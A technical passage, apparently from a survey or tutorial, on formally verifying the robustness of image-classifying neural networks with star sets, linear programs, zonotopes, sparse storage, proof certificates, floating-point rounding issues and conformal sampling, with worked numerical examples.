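Attacks found no misclassified image for the seven-layer network, so the zeros in the last row are probably due to the verifiers' limits. Xiao, Chen and colleagues attribute Ti-Lin's advantage inside α,β-CROWN to branch and bound, which removes the error from the ReLU layer that precedes the pooling layer. They recommend MaxLin when a single sloping line bounds that ReLU from above, and consider the two methods complementary.

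They also compared Ti-Lin with OSIP, a verifier that rewrites max pooling with ReLUs. Ti-Lin's results were up to 65 per cent better, and it ran up to 421 times as fast. This doesn't show whether rewriting is a poor choice in general, because CAPM also rewrites max pooling and neither team compared CAPM with MaxLin or Ti-Lin.

### Why many benchmarks avoid max pooling

Max pooling is common in image classifiers such as VGG16 but rare in verification benchmarks. Bai and colleagues found that some verification papers give no method for handling max pooling, while others give a method but test only networks without max pooling. They had to add max pooling layers to standard benchmark networks to run their comparison. Tran and colleagues found only one CIFAR-10 network with max pooling in the collection that accompanies DeepZ and DeepPoly, and it classified 48 of the 100 test images correctly.

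The rules of the annual competition may also play a part. Kaulen and colleagues explain that a benchmark enters the regular track only if at least half of the participating teams vote for it. Teams have little reason to vote for benchmarks with layers that their tools handle badly. In 2025, the VGG16 benchmark was in the extended track, although its size may have deterred teams as much as its pooling layers. The star-based tools NNV and nnenum both entered it.

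A network designer can avoid the problem by using average pooling, which is exact for an ImageStar, or by shrinking the array with a convolution of stride 2. For a 28 × 28 channel that a 2 × 2 window or a stride of 2 reduces to 14 × 14, the relaxed method adds at most this many predicate variables:

| Layers | New variables |
|---|---|
| Convolution, ReLU, max pooling | 784 + 196 = 980 |
| Convolution, max pooling, ReLU | 196 + 196 = 392 |
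| Convolution, ReLU, average pooling | 784 |
| Convolution with stride 2, ReLU | 196 |

The first two rows describe the same function. ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, so taking the largest number in a window gives the same result whether ReLU comes before or after pooling. A verifier can therefore swap the two layers without changing the network's output. The other two rows describe different networks, which need their own training and may be less accurate, and a proof for one of them does not apply to the original classifier.

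Average pooling can also reduce the effect of a disturbance. In the example, the average is 2.25 + 0.25α, so its range has a width of 1, while the maximum ranges from 3 to 6, a width of 3. If all four pixels can rise or fall together by up to 2, there is no reduction, because the average and the maximum both vary by up to 2 in either direction.

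## Pixel ranges, linear programs and memory

A verifier can't process a ReLU or max pooling layer without bounds on the layer's inputs. For a ReLU, the bounds l and u determine whether the neuron is stable and, if it isn't, how large its triangle relaxation is. For max pooling, they rule out pixels that can't be the largest in their window and cap the new predicate variable. Finding these bounds can take most of the running time, and storing the resulting sets can exhaust the memory.

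### Quick bounds and exact bounds

Every number in the array has the form x = a + g₁α₁ + … + gₘαₘ. If each predicate variable αᵢ lies between pᵢ and qᵢ, a quick lower bound on x is

a + min(g₁p₁, g₁q₁) + … + min(gₘpₘ, gₘqₘ).

The quick upper bound uses the same formula with max in place of min. Calculating these bounds takes only a few multiplications per generator, but it leaves out every inequality that links one predicate variable to another. Finding the exact bounds requires solving two LPs, one that minimises x and one that maximises it, both subject to Cα ≤ d.

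Take the example image with rows (0, 4) and (2, 3). Let its top-right pixel rise by α₁ and its bottom-left pixel by α₂, where neither is negative and α₁ + α₂ ≤ 2. A filter that adds these two pixels and has a bias of −9 outputs

4 + 2 − 9 + α₁ + α₂ = −3 + α₁ + α₂.

Each variable alone can reach 2, so the quick range is [−3, 1] and the neuron appears unstable. The LPs include the joint limit and give [−3, −1], so the neuron always outputs 0. A verifier using the quick range would split or relax this neuron unnecessarily. If the filter instead subtracts the second pixel from the first, the output is 2 + α₁ − α₂, and both methods give [0, 4].

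For a box, the quick bounds are exact up to the first nonlinear layer, because no inequality links the variables. The triangle relaxation then adds inequalities that do. In the running example, the relaxed ReLU outputs β₁ and β₂ range over [0, 3] and [0, 2], so the quick range of β₁ − β₂ is [−2, 3]. The LPs also use the constraints that tie both outputs to α, which gives the narrower range [−0.5, 1.5] found earlier.

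### Solving fewer linear programs

Tran and colleagues estimated that finding the exact range of every pixel in a 224 × 224 × 32 set would take about 10 hours at 0.01 seconds per linear program. Such a set has 1,605,632 pixels, counting each channel separately, so two linear programs per pixel take 8.9 hours. The first convolutional layer of VGG16 has 64 output channels, so it would take almost 18 hours.

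The verifier reduces the number of LPs by working in two stages. It first computes the quick range of every pixel. This range always contains the exact one, so if it doesn't cross zero, the neuron is certainly stable and needs no LP. It then solves LPs only for the remaining neurons. The search for max pooling candidates follows the same two stages.

The first stage works especially well for local disturbances. If only one pixel of the image changes, at most 576 of the 3.2 million values after VGG16's first convolution have a range wider than zero.

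Even with this filtering, solving LPs took most of the running time in the VGG19 profile mentioned earlier, which used a set halfway between a bell pepper image and a successful attack. A faster convolution would therefore have helped little, and Tran and colleagues wrote that the way to speed up the method was to solve fewer LPs.

A verifier that splits neurons can solve fewer linear programs (LPs) because it needs only the sign of each neuron's input, not its whole range. Bak describes how running the network on one image from the set can show which bound matters. If a neuron's input is positive for that image, the verifier needs only the minimum, which takes one LP. The neuron is unstable if that minimum is negative and stable otherwise. The triangle relaxation still needs both bounds for an unstable neuron.

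### Pre-filtering with a zonotope

A more precise first stage leaves fewer neurons that need LPs. In zonotope pre-filtering, the verifier propagates both the star and a zonotope that contains it through the network. The zonotope's coefficients range independently over [−1, 1], so its bounds are a ± (|g₁| + … + |gₘ|) and require no LP.

In the running example, a zonotope encloses the first ReLU output between 0.75 + 0.75α and 1.5 + 0.75α, and the second between 0.5α and 1 + 0.5α. Their difference therefore lies between −0.25 + 0.25α and 1.5 + 0.25α. Most of the dependence on α cancels, whereas the quick bounds ignore the connection between the two outputs altogether. With α between −2 and 2, the ranges are:

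| Method | Range of the difference | LPs |
|---|---|---|
| Quick bounds | [−2, 3] | 0 |
| Zonotope | [−0.75, 2] | 0 |
| LPs on the relaxed star | [−0.5, 1.5] | 2 |
| True range | [0, 1] | – |

Suppose the next layer computes this difference plus a bias of 1. The zonotope gives a range of [0.25, 3], which proves the neuron is stable. The quick range is [−1, 4], so without the zonotope the verifier would have to solve LPs to reach the same conclusion.

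The verifier uses the zonotope only as a filter and still uses the star for neurons that the zonotope can't settle. If the verifier splits the star, the zonotope can't represent the new inequality, so it may become much larger than the piece of the star it encloses.

### Relaxed stars

A verifier can also leave some of the remaining LPs unsolved and use the estimated bounds instead. *Robustness Verification of Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks Using Relaxed Reachability* (2021) introduced this method for networks that label every pixel of an image, and it also applies to classifiers. The user chooses what percentage of the LPs to solve. The method significantly reduced verification time for networks where most of that time was spent on ReLU layers.

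VeriVITAL's *Star Set Reachability* describes the corresponding setting in NNV, a relaxation factor between 0 and 1. At 0, the tool solves all the LPs, and at 1 it uses only estimates. Any value is sound, because estimated ranges only make the triangles larger.

For values in between, NNV must choose which neurons get an LP. It can choose them at random or rank them by the width of the estimated range, the size of the bounds, or the area of the triangle. The triangle for a range [l, u] has a base of −l and a height of u, so its area is −lu/2. A neuron with an estimated range of [−1, 9] has a wider range than one with [−4, 4], 10 compared with 8, but a smaller triangle, with an area of 4.5 compared with 8. Ranking by area therefore gives priority to the second neuron, whose relaxation adds more false points. None of these rankings measures how strongly a neuron affects the margin, so the verifier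 may solve LPs for neurons that hardly matter for the proof.

Skipping LPs can also increase memory use. In the filter example above, the LP would have shown that the neuron always outputs 0. Without the LP, the verifier adds a predicate variable, a generator image and three constraints, and these make every later LP larger.

Kaulen and colleagues report that in the 2025 competition, NNV first tried a relaxed star, then the tighter over-approximation with zonotope pre-filtering, and finally exact analysis. This order saves time on easy cases, but on hard cases the failed attempts add to the total time.

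### Parallel processing and GPUs

The LPs that bound the pixels of one layer don't depend on each other, so an over-approximate analysis can solve them in parallel on several processor cores, just as an exact analysis can process its pieces in parallel. VeriVITAL recommends using an LP to check whether a piece is empty, because an empty piece needs no further work and would otherwise keep splitting.

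Graphics processors (GPUs) offer far more parallelism than ordinary processors, but they suit large matrix multiplications better than thousands of separate linear programs, each of which follows its own sequence of steps. NNV and nnenum ran their star-based analyses on ordinary processors in the 2025 competition. CORA, which uses zonotopes, and α,β-CROWN, which uses linear bounds, processed batches of subproblems on a GPU.

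α,β-CROWN can take a constraint into account without solving an LP. In the filter example, the quick upper bound on −3 + α₁ + α₂ was 1 because it ignored the constraint α₁ + α₂ ≤ 2. For any number λ ≥ 0, adding λ(2 − α₁ − α₂) to the output can't lower it for any image in the set, so

−3 + α₁ + α₂ ≤ −3 + 2λ + (1 − λ)(α₁ + α₂).

The quick method can now bound the right-hand side. It gives 1 for λ = 0, 0 for λ = ½ and the exact answer, −1, for λ = 1. Every λ ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can improve λ with a few steps of gradient descent and stop at any time. An LP solver would find the best λ, but a good one is enough here.

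α,β-CROWN uses such multipliers for the sign conditions that splitting introduces. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, it can evaluate thousands of subproblems at once this way, as batches of matrix multiplications.

### How much memory an ImageStar needs

Storing the generators of an ImageStar as ordinary arrays of double-precision numbers takes

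height × width × channels × generators × 8 bytes.

Tran and colleagues give the example of a 224 × 224 × 64 set with 100 generators, which could result from 100 unstable neurons in the first ReLU layer of VGG19. The formula gives 2,569,011,200 bytes, or 2.57 GB. Their figure of about 2.4 GB is the same amount in binary gigabytes (2³⁰ bytes each).

With more generators, the same layer soon exceeds the memory of any ordinary computer:

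| Generators | Memory |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2.57 GB |
| 3,000 | 77 GB |
| 150,528 (every input value varies) | 3.87 TB |

The last row doesn't include the generators that the ReLU layer adds. Each unstable neuron adds an image of 3.2 million numbers (25.7 MB), all but one of them zero. If one per cent of the layer's neurons were unstable, the new generators would take another 825 GB.

An over-approximation can therefore be faster than exact analysis, which adds no generators, and still run out of memory.

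The constraint matrix grows too. If a box with 1,000 generators passes through layers with 10,000 unstable neurons in total, the relaxed set has 11,000 predicate variables and 32,000 constraints. Its constraint matrix alone takes 2.8 GB if the program stores every entry.

### Storing only the non-zero numbers

Most numbers in the generators are zero in the early layers. If all 150,528 input values vary, each generator has at most 576 non-zero numbers after VGG16's first convolution. Storing only the non-zero numbers for all generators takes 0.69 GB plus the space for their positions, compared with 3.87 TB for the full arrays. The saving shrinks as later convolutions spread each disturbance over more positions.

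Tran and colleagues implemented two standard formats for StarV's lists of non-zero numbers. The coordinate format (COO) stores a row and column number with each value, while the compressed sparse row format (CSR) groups the values by row, so it doesn't need to repeat the row number for each one.

StarV's sparse formats needed at most 38.91 MB for a VGG16 set with 20 attacked pixels, while ordinary ImageStars needed up to 0.59 GB. Tran and colleagues call this an 18-fold saving, but their figures give a factor of about 15. The formula gives 0.54 GB for an anchor and 20 generators after the first convolution, close to the 0.59 GB measured. The anchor alone takes 25.7 MB in double precision, so it probably accounts for most of the sparse total.

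Tran and colleagues also attacked between 200 and 3,000 pixels of an image of corn, on a computer with 125.7 GB of memory:

| Attacked pixels | Predicate variables at the output | CSR | COO | Ordinary ImageStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 358 | 643 s | 871 s | out of memory |
| 400 | 642 | 1,089 s | 1,543 s | out of memory |
| 1,000 | 1,613 | 2,512 s | 4,077 s | out of memory |
| 3,000 | 4,871 | 7,709 s | 17,362 s | out of memory |

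StarV proved all four cases with either sparse format, but each pixel could change by at most a thousandth of a grey level. The results show that the encoding can handle thousands of generators, but they give little evidence of VGG16's robustness to changes a camera could record.

Sparse storage can slow StarV down when memory isn't short. With the smallest disturbance on the largest of the 2020 paper's three MNIST networks, StarV took 0.19 seconds per image using ordinary ImageStars, 0.53 using CSR and 0.69 using COO. With the largest disturbance on the medium network, however, CSR was faster, taking 0.64 seconds compared with 0.86 for ordinary ImageStars.

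Removing predicate variables also saves memory. StarV does this for recurrent networks, which process sequences step by step, by limiting how many layers' worth of variables it keeps. It proved the fewest cases when it used the strongest reduction with estimated ranges. Sparse storage avoids this disadvantage because it represents exactly the same set.

### Whether the input set is the main limit

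Tran and colleagues argued in 2020 that the size of the input set affects verification more than anything else. They believed that all methods, including their own, could handle large networks only with small input sets, because large sets cause explosive growth in running time, memory use and over-approximation.

Their MNIST measurements support the claim for ImageStars. These are the times for 100 images under the darkening attack described earlier, in which δ sets the width of each attacked pixel's range:

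| Network | 15 pixels, δ = 0.005 | 15 pixels, δ = 0.015 | 25 pixels, δ = 0.015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 16 s | 53 s | 119 s |
| Medium | 52 s | 749 s | 2,462 s |
| Large | 67 s | 489 s | 1,523 s |

On the smallest set, the large network took about four times as long to verify as the small one. From the smallest set to the largest, verification time grew 23-fold for the large network and 47-fold for the medium one. The medium network also took longer than the large one on both of the larger sets, so a network's size is a poor guide to its verification time.

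The number of attacked pixels and the width of their ranges affect verification time differently. Tripling δ on the medium network multiplied the time by 14, although the number of generators in the input set stayed the same. In StarV's VGG16 tests, attacking 15 times as many pixels took only 12 times as long, probably because very narrow ranges make few neurons unstable. With 3,000 attacked pixels, the nonlinear layers added only 1,871 predicate variables.

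Analysis time also depends on the network. When Tran and colleagues doubled the length of the input segment in the VGG tests halfway to the attack, the time for exact analysis of VGG19 rose from 234 to 1,770 seconds, while VGG16 took about 64 seconds in both cases. The number of unstable neurons, which depends on the network and on where the input set lies, probably explains analysis time better than the size of the set alone.

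The star can become large even when the input is a single fixed image. Tumlin and colleagues find that when the weights vary instead of the pixels, wide layers, or several layers with varying weights, greatly increase the star's dimension and the time needed to solve later linear programs.

The argument does not hold for every method. The 2020 paper's comparison with the zonotope verifier DeepZ provides a counterexample for running time. On a CIFAR-10 network, the ImageStar method took 78 seconds at a disturbance bound of 0.005 and 468 seconds at 0.015. DeepZ, which solves no LPs, took 115 and 129 seconds at the same bounds.

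Memory use in verifiers based on linear bounds depends mainly on the network, because the widths of its layers, not how far each input may move, determine the sizes of the matrices. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* tested a network with 4,096 inputs and one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons. Computing bounds for a batch of 2,048 inputs took 26.8 GB on one GPU. Dividing the matrices between two GPUs halved the memory on each, but made the bounds much looser on deeper networks. Dividing only the stored weights, and reassembling each layer's weights when needed, reduced peak memory by 34 to 39 per cent on wide networks without changing the bounds.

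Relaxation errors grow with the pixel ranges, so any verifier that relaxes neurons will eventually have to split them or return "unknown". NNV's newest version also offers a sampling mode that avoids this limit, but its guarantees are only probabilistic. Its computing time depends on how long the network takes to run, not on the number of unstable neurons.

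## From the output set to a robustness claim

After the last layer, the verifier has a set of possible outputs and must decide whether the correct class always has the largest logit. Each logit is still a linear function of the predicate variables. Write c(y) for the anchor's entry for the correct class y, and vᵢ(y) for the entry of generator vᵢ. The margin of y over a competing class j is then

c(y) − c(j) + (v₁(y) − v₁(j))α₁ + … + (vₘ(y) − vₘ(j))αₘ.

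The verifier minimises this expression subject to Cα ≤ d, which is a linear program (LP). If the minimum is positive for every competing class, the network is robust on the whole disturbance set. The test takes one LP per competing class, which means 9 for the ten MNIST digits and 999 for the 1,000 classes of VGG16. If exact analysis has split the set into several ImageStars, each one has to pass.

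If a minimum is zero or negative and the output set is exact, the LP's solution corresponds to a real image that the network misclassifies or leaves tied, so the property is violated. If the output set is an over-approximation, the solution may be spurious, so the verdict is "unknown" unless running the network on the corresponding image confirms the error.

### Softmax and ties

Many classifiers end with a softmax layer, which converts the logits into probabilities. The probability of class k is exp(fₖ) divided by the sum of exp(fⱼ) over all classes. A larger logit has a larger exponential, and the divisor is the same for every class, so the class with the largest logit also has the largest probability. Tran and colleagues therefore leave out the softmax layer and test the output set of the last fully connected layer. This also avoids a curved function that an ImageStar can't represent exactly.

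A minimum margin of exactly 0 means that some image produces a tie. Most software returns whichever tied class comes first in its list, which may not be the correct one. The definition of local robustness used so far counts a tie as a failure, but *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) requires only that the margin is never negative, so a tie meets its definition.

### The verdicts in the running example

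To complete the running example, let r₁ and r₂ be the two ReLU outputs, and let the network have two classes with logits r₁ + 0.25 and r₂. The first class is correct. Exact analysis produced three pieces, and the table also gives their margins for a second network, in which −0.1 replaces 0.25:

| Values of α | (r₁, r₂) | Margin with 0.25 | Margin with −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 to −1 | (0, 0) | 0.25 | −0.1 |
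| −1 to 0 | (1 + α, 0) | 1.25 + α | 0.9 + α |
| 0 to 2 | (1 + α, α) | 1.25 | 0.9 |

For the first network, the minimum over all three pieces is 0.25, which proves robustness. The relaxed set includes a false point at α = −1 that lowers its minimum to −0.25, so the verdict becomes "unknown" solely because of the over-approximation.

A verifier could also compare the ranges of the logits. When Tran and colleagues plotted these ranges for VGG19 on one input set, the range for "bell pepper" lay above all the others, which proves that the network is robust on that set. But ranges can overlap even when the network is robust. In the example, the exact ranges are [0.25, 3.25] and [0, 2]. Comparing their ends gives a lower bound of 0.25 − 2 = −1.75 on the margin, but no image has that margin, because the first logit is 0.25 only if α ≤ −1 and the second is 2 only if α = 2. The LP avoids this problem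 because it minimises the difference between the logits.

### Recovering the counterexamples

The second network misclassifies some images. To find all of them, the verifier adds the inequality "margin ≤ 0" to each exact piece. The first piece satisfies it everywhere, the second only for α ≤ −0.9, and the third nowhere. At α = −0.9 the two logits are equal, so the misclassified images are those with α in [−2, −0.9). The top-right pixel is 4 + α, so the network fails whenever this pixel is at least 2 and less than 3.1.

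Combining the original anchor and generator with the new constraints gives an ImageStar of counterexamples. In larger networks, the full counterexample set is usually a union of many such ImageStars.

The relaxed set gives less information. Its lowest margin for the second network is −0.6, again at α = −1. Running the network on that image gives the logits −0.1 and 0, so the image is a real counterexample and the verdict is "violated". The relaxed set doesn't determine exactly which other images fail, but it does rule some out. All the margins it allows are positive for every α above 0.2, so every counterexample must have an α between −2 and 0.2.

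Tran and colleagues obtained such a counterexample set for VGG19, using one of the very short segments described earlier, which lay 98 per cent of the way to a successful attack. Exact analysis took 68 seconds and produced images that the network labelled "strawberry" instead of "bell pepper". Over-approximation took 64 seconds and returned "unknown".

### What one proof covers

A robustness proof applies to one image, one network and one disturbance set. The proof for the first network above covers images whose top-right pixel is between 2 and 6 and whose other pixels are exactly 0, 2 and 3. It doesn't cover an image whose bottom-left pixel is 2.1.

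The proof also holds only for the weights that the verifier analysed. Retraining the network or storing its weights with fewer digits changes them, so either one requires a new proof unless the verifier allowed for a range of weights, as ModelStar does.

The correct label is also an assumption, because it comes from a person or a dataset and the verifier can't check it. If someone has labelled a 7 as a 1, a successful proof shows that the network classifies every image in the set as a 1. A similar problem arises if the allowed disturbance is large enough to turn a 1 into a 7, because the proof then guarantees the wrong label for part of the set.

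### What "percentage verified" means

Papers usually summarise many separate proofs as a percentage. Tran and colleagues report 71 per cent for their small MNIST network with 25 attacked pixels on average and δ = 0.015. They built one disturbance set from each of 100 test images and used the ImageStar method to prove that the network classifies every image correctly in 71 of the sets. The other 29 may contain misclassified images, or the over-approximation may have been too loose to prove that they don't.

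The percentage therefore depends on the verifier as well as the network. A version of DeepPoly proved 65 of the same 100 sets robust. On the medium network, ImageStars proved 88 sets robust and DeepPoly proved 38.

The percentage of images a tool verifies also depends on which images the researchers chose. Tran and colleagues used only images that the networks classified correctly. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) instead reports verified robust accuracy, the share of all test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier certifies. Some benchmarks deliberately favour hard cases. Kaulen and colleagues describe one based on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, whose designers removed every image that a fast verifier could prove robust. About 18 per cent of the remaining cases have known adversarial examples.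 A tool's percentage on this benchmark is therefore a poor guide to its results on ordinary photographs.

If the 100 images were a random sample, 71 successes would suggest that the verifier can prove robustness for roughly 61 to 79 per cent of similar images. This estimate would apply only to images from the same source and to the same kind of disturbance, and each unseen image would still need its own proof of robustness.

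The remaining 29 per cent is not a probability of error, because the chance that a classifier fails in use depends on which images it receives and how often each disturbance occurs, and verification measures neither. A camera may never turn the brightest pixels of a digit almost black, or it may produce a worse disturbance that the set does not include.

### Global robustness

Proving robustness for every image in a test set does not cover other images. Global robustness, in its simplest form, requires any two inputs that differ by at most ε to receive the same class. As *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* explains, no non-trivial classifier can satisfy this, because inputs on either side of a class boundary can be arbitrarily close together. In the example, the second network's predicted class changes when the top-right pixel is 3.1, so images with values of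 3.09 and 3.11 receive different classes.

The 2026 paper therefore considers only confident predictions, those with a softmax probability above a threshold τ. The asymmetric version of the property requires every neighbour of a confidently classified input to be given the same class. The symmetric version requires this only if the network is confident about both inputs. Suppose τ is 80 per cent and the network labels one image "dog" with 95 per cent confidence and a neighbouring image "cat" with 60 per cent. This pair violates the asymmetric property but not the symmetric one. The symmetric version is weaker, but it is reasonable if a person reviews all the uncertain cases.

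To prove either version, the paper's tool, TwoSafe, follows two inputs x and y through the network together. For a single input value between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, it writes

x = 0.5 + 0.45e₁ + 0.05e₂ and y = 0.5 + 0.45e₁ + 0.05e₃,

where e₁, e₂ and e₃ each range over [−1, 1]. The shared coefficient e₁ moves both inputs together, and the other two let them differ by up to 0.1. This encoding covers exactly the permitted pairs.

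TwoSafe also propagates a separate zonotope for the difference between the two runs. Without it, the approximation errors in the two runs would appear unrelated. At an unstable neuron whose input ranges over [−1, 1], two identical inputs could then seem to produce outputs that differ by up to 1, whereas the difference zonotope gives a difference of 0.

At the output, TwoSafe uses linear programs to check, for each pair of different classes j and k, whether the first run could favour j while the second favours k, both with enough confidence. A softmax probability above τ means that the winning logit exceeds every other logit by more than ln(τ/(1 − τ)), about 2.2 for τ = 0.9. These conditions are linear in the logits. If no pair has a solution, the property holds.

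None of the networks TwoSafe was tested on classifies images. The largest recognises human activities from 561 sensor measurements and has 500 ReLUs, while the earlier method had handled only networks with up to 15. On this largest network, for ε = 0.01 and τ = 0.9, the tool proved the symmetric property in 11 seconds but could neither prove nor refute the asymmetric one within two hours. For τ = 0.6, it found a counterexample to the symmetric property.

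Global robustness also doesn't imply that any label is correct. A network that always answers "cat" satisfies even the simplest version.

### Real arithmetic and deployed code

The proofs so far assume that the network computes with real numbers. Deployed networks usually use floating-point numbers, and rounding makes their results depend on the order of operations. In an example from Szász and colleagues, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ in double precision gives 0 if the computer rounds down after each step, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Processors that add many numbers in parallel may use different orders on different machines, or even on different runs.

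Kaulen and colleagues report that in the 2025 verification competition, some counterexamples violated the property on one type of hardware but not on another, a problem they had not encountered in previous years. They therefore scored the results twice, once accepting a counterexample only if it violated the property on the organisers' machine, and once allowing a tolerance of 10⁻⁶.

With the tolerance, the number of incorrect results across all tools in the regular track rose from 62 to 495. According to the tools' totals, all 433 additional errors were claimed proofs, including 382 from SobolBox and 19 from NNV. Some of these proofs may be valid. An image with a margin of 0.0000005 is correctly classified, but the tolerance can make it count as a counterexample, so that a valid proof looks like an error.

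Murray investigated how often rounding invalidates a proof, using a verifier based on Lipschitz constants. Such a constant limits how fast a margin can change as the input moves. The verifier certifies an image if each margin exceeds the constant times the size of the disturbance. It calculates with exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof of correctness. Even so, when the network ran in single precision, Murray found misclassified neighbours about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ away from some certified inputs. At the standard disturbance sizes of 0.141 to 0.3, a search among ordinary 8-bit images found no false certificate for the three naturally trained networks.

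The result changed when Murray manipulated the weights of an MNIST network, adding 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracting the combined effect at the output. This makes almost no difference in real arithmetic, but in single precision the huge intermediate numbers cause large rounding errors. Accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent, and the tool still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of them, Murray found another ordinary image within the certified distance that the network classified differently. The same manipulation of a CIFAR-10 network produced 370 false certificates.

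Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the environment they are running in. For example, the sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision, so later layers can use it to switch the network's behaviour. Such a network can behave well in the version the verifier analyses and misclassify most inputs after deployment. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. Verifying in exact arithmetic doesn't help, because the verifier still analyses a different function from the one that runs.

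One remedy is to require a larger margin. If rounding changes each logit by at most η for every image in the set, a minimum margin above 2η is enough. In the running example, the minimum of 0.25 would be enough for errors below 0.125 in each logit, not counting the LP solver's rounding. Finding a guaranteed η is the difficult part. Murray derives such a bound for fully connected networks, along with conditions that rule out overflow, meaning numbers too large for the format. The proof assistant Rocq has checked the theory, though not the Python program that applies it.

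Murray's method takes milliseconds per image and, among the networks tested, substantially reduced the share of verified images only for CIFAR-10. GPUPoly, a verifier by Müller and colleagues that runs on graphics processors, also accounts for rounding in the network, but in single precision it proved almost nothing on four of the five image networks in Murray's comparison.

Another possibility is to verify the program code, including every rounding step, with general software verifiers, but these are far from replacing specialised neural network verifiers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested general verifiers on 912 such tasks. In the basic configuration, ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones, but ran out of time or memory on the other 750. CBMC gave 371 correct answers but also reported 121 violations that didn't exist.

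Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as an alternative. It stores numbers with a fixed number of digits after the point, which makes rounding errors easier to bound. They know of no verifier that is sound when the order of operations varies unpredictably. For now, a deployment that needs a strict guarantee should therefore at least fix the hardware, the precision and the order of operations.

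### Proofs that another program can check

Errors can also come from bugs in the verifier. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer point out in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* that a claimed proof usually comes with no evidence. They and several other groups have the verifier write down its proof so that a much simpler program can check it.

For methods that split neurons and solve linear programs, the proof is a tree. According to *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), the tree reproduces the verifier's splits, and each final case comes with non-negative multipliers for its inequalities to prove that the case contains no counterexample. Multiplying each inequality by its multiplier and adding the results gives a contradiction such as 0 ≤ −1, so the inequalities have no common solution. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a system of linear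 inequalities has no solution.

The proof for the first network in the running example has four cases, one for each combination of signs:

- If both ReLU inputs are negative, the margin is 0.25, so a counterexample would require 0.25 ≤ 0.
- If only the second input is negative, the margin is 1.25 + α. A counterexample would require α ≤ −1.25, while this case has −α ≤ 1. Adding the two gives 0 ≤ −0.25.
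- If both inputs are positive, the margin is 1.25, so a counterexample would require 1.25 ≤ 0.
- If only the first input is negative, α ≤ −1 and −α ≤ 0. Adding these gives 0 ≤ −1, so the case contains no images.

A checker only has to confirm that the cases cover all possibilities, that their inequalities match the network, and that the sums are right. It doesn't need to solve any linear programs. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that the time to check each certificate grows linearly with the number of non-zero entries in the inequalities and the length of the fractions. The checker uses exact fractions, so its result doesn't depend on the LP solver's tolerances.

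The difficulty is the size of the complete proof. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that this size depends heavily on the number of splits, and that storing the proof can take a lot of memory even for a small network.

The checker must also be reliable. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains that Marabou's original checker was part of Marabou itself. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2025), Desmartin, Isac and colleagues wrote a separate version and proved it correct with Imandra, a programming language that is also a theorem prover. Duong and colleagues designed a proof format that different verifiers can share and a checking algorithm that they proved correct. In *PICID* (2025), Isac, Refaeli and colleagues combined Marabou with a logic solver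 and used Alethe, an existing proof format with an independent checker. Their tool produced valid proofs in the vast majority of tests.

*TorchLean* (2026) instead builds verification methods inside the theorem prover Lean. It includes a proof that interval arithmetic gives sound bounds, but the work to reproduce all of α,β-CROWN in Lean is still in progress.

Few verifiers can produce proofs so far, and Kaulen and colleagues call requiring them in the competition a longer-term goal. The exact ImageStar method divides the disturbance set by the signs of neurons, as these proof trees do, so it could in principle produce the same kind of evidence. However, a checked proof about a network that uses real-number arithmetic doesn't account for rounding in the deployed network.

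### Reachable sets from samples

When a network is too large for any of these methods, NNV's sampling mode can estimate the output set with a statistical technique called conformal inference. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, describe one version for networks that label every pixel of an image:

1. Choose a probability distribution over the disturbance set, draw some images from it, and run the network on them.
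2. Form the convex hull of the outputs, the smallest convex set that contains them all.
3. Draw a second group of m images, called the calibration set. For each one, find the point in the hull nearest to the network's output, and measure the error between the two.
4. Sort the errors and choose one near the top of the list, such as the second largest, as the threshold.
5. Enlarge the hull by a box based on this threshold.

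For networks with very many outputs, Hashemi and colleagues first compress the outputs to fewer dimensions, and the errors they measure include the loss from compression. An earlier version of the method trained a small ReLU network to approximate the large one and calculated the small network's reachable set with NNV. That calculation ran out of time or memory when many pixels were disturbed.

The guarantee has two levels because the calibration images are random. The coverage is the probability that a new image from the same distribution has its output in the final set. The confidence is the probability that the calibration sample was good enough to achieve this coverage. Suppose the desired coverage is 99.9 per cent, and let q be the error that only 0.1 per cent of images exceed. If the threshold is the second-largest error, it falls below q only when at most one of the m calibration images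 has an error above q. The probability of this is

0.999ᵐ + m × 0.001 × 0.999ᵐ⁻¹.

For m = 8,000 this is about 0.003, so the confidence is 99.7 per cent. Tumlin and colleagues use 9,230 calibration images to raise it to 99.9 per cent.

The final set can omit outputs that the network produces. In the running example, suppose the largest sampled α is 1.99, so the hull ends at (2.99, 1.99). If the error threshold is 0.008, the enlarged set ends at (2.998, 1.998) and leaves out the outputs for α above 1.998. When α is equally likely to take any value between −2 and 2, these outputs come from only 0.05 per cent of the images, which the guarantee permits.

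An attacker would look for such rare images. Suppose a network fails only when 20 particular pixels are all in the upper half of their ranges. If the pixels vary independently and uniformly, this happens in about one image in a million, so a set with 99.9 per cent coverage may miss the failure completely. The guarantee applies only to the distribution that supplied the samples, and a different distribution would change which images are rare.

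In return, the method can handle much larger networks. Hashemi and colleagues analysed a network with 12.5 million parameters on colour images of 720 × 960 pixels, which took 18 minutes on average. Tumlin and colleagues checked three properties of a small object detector in about two minutes each. NNV reported that all three held, but only with the stated coverage and confidence, which does not prove that they hold for every image in the set.

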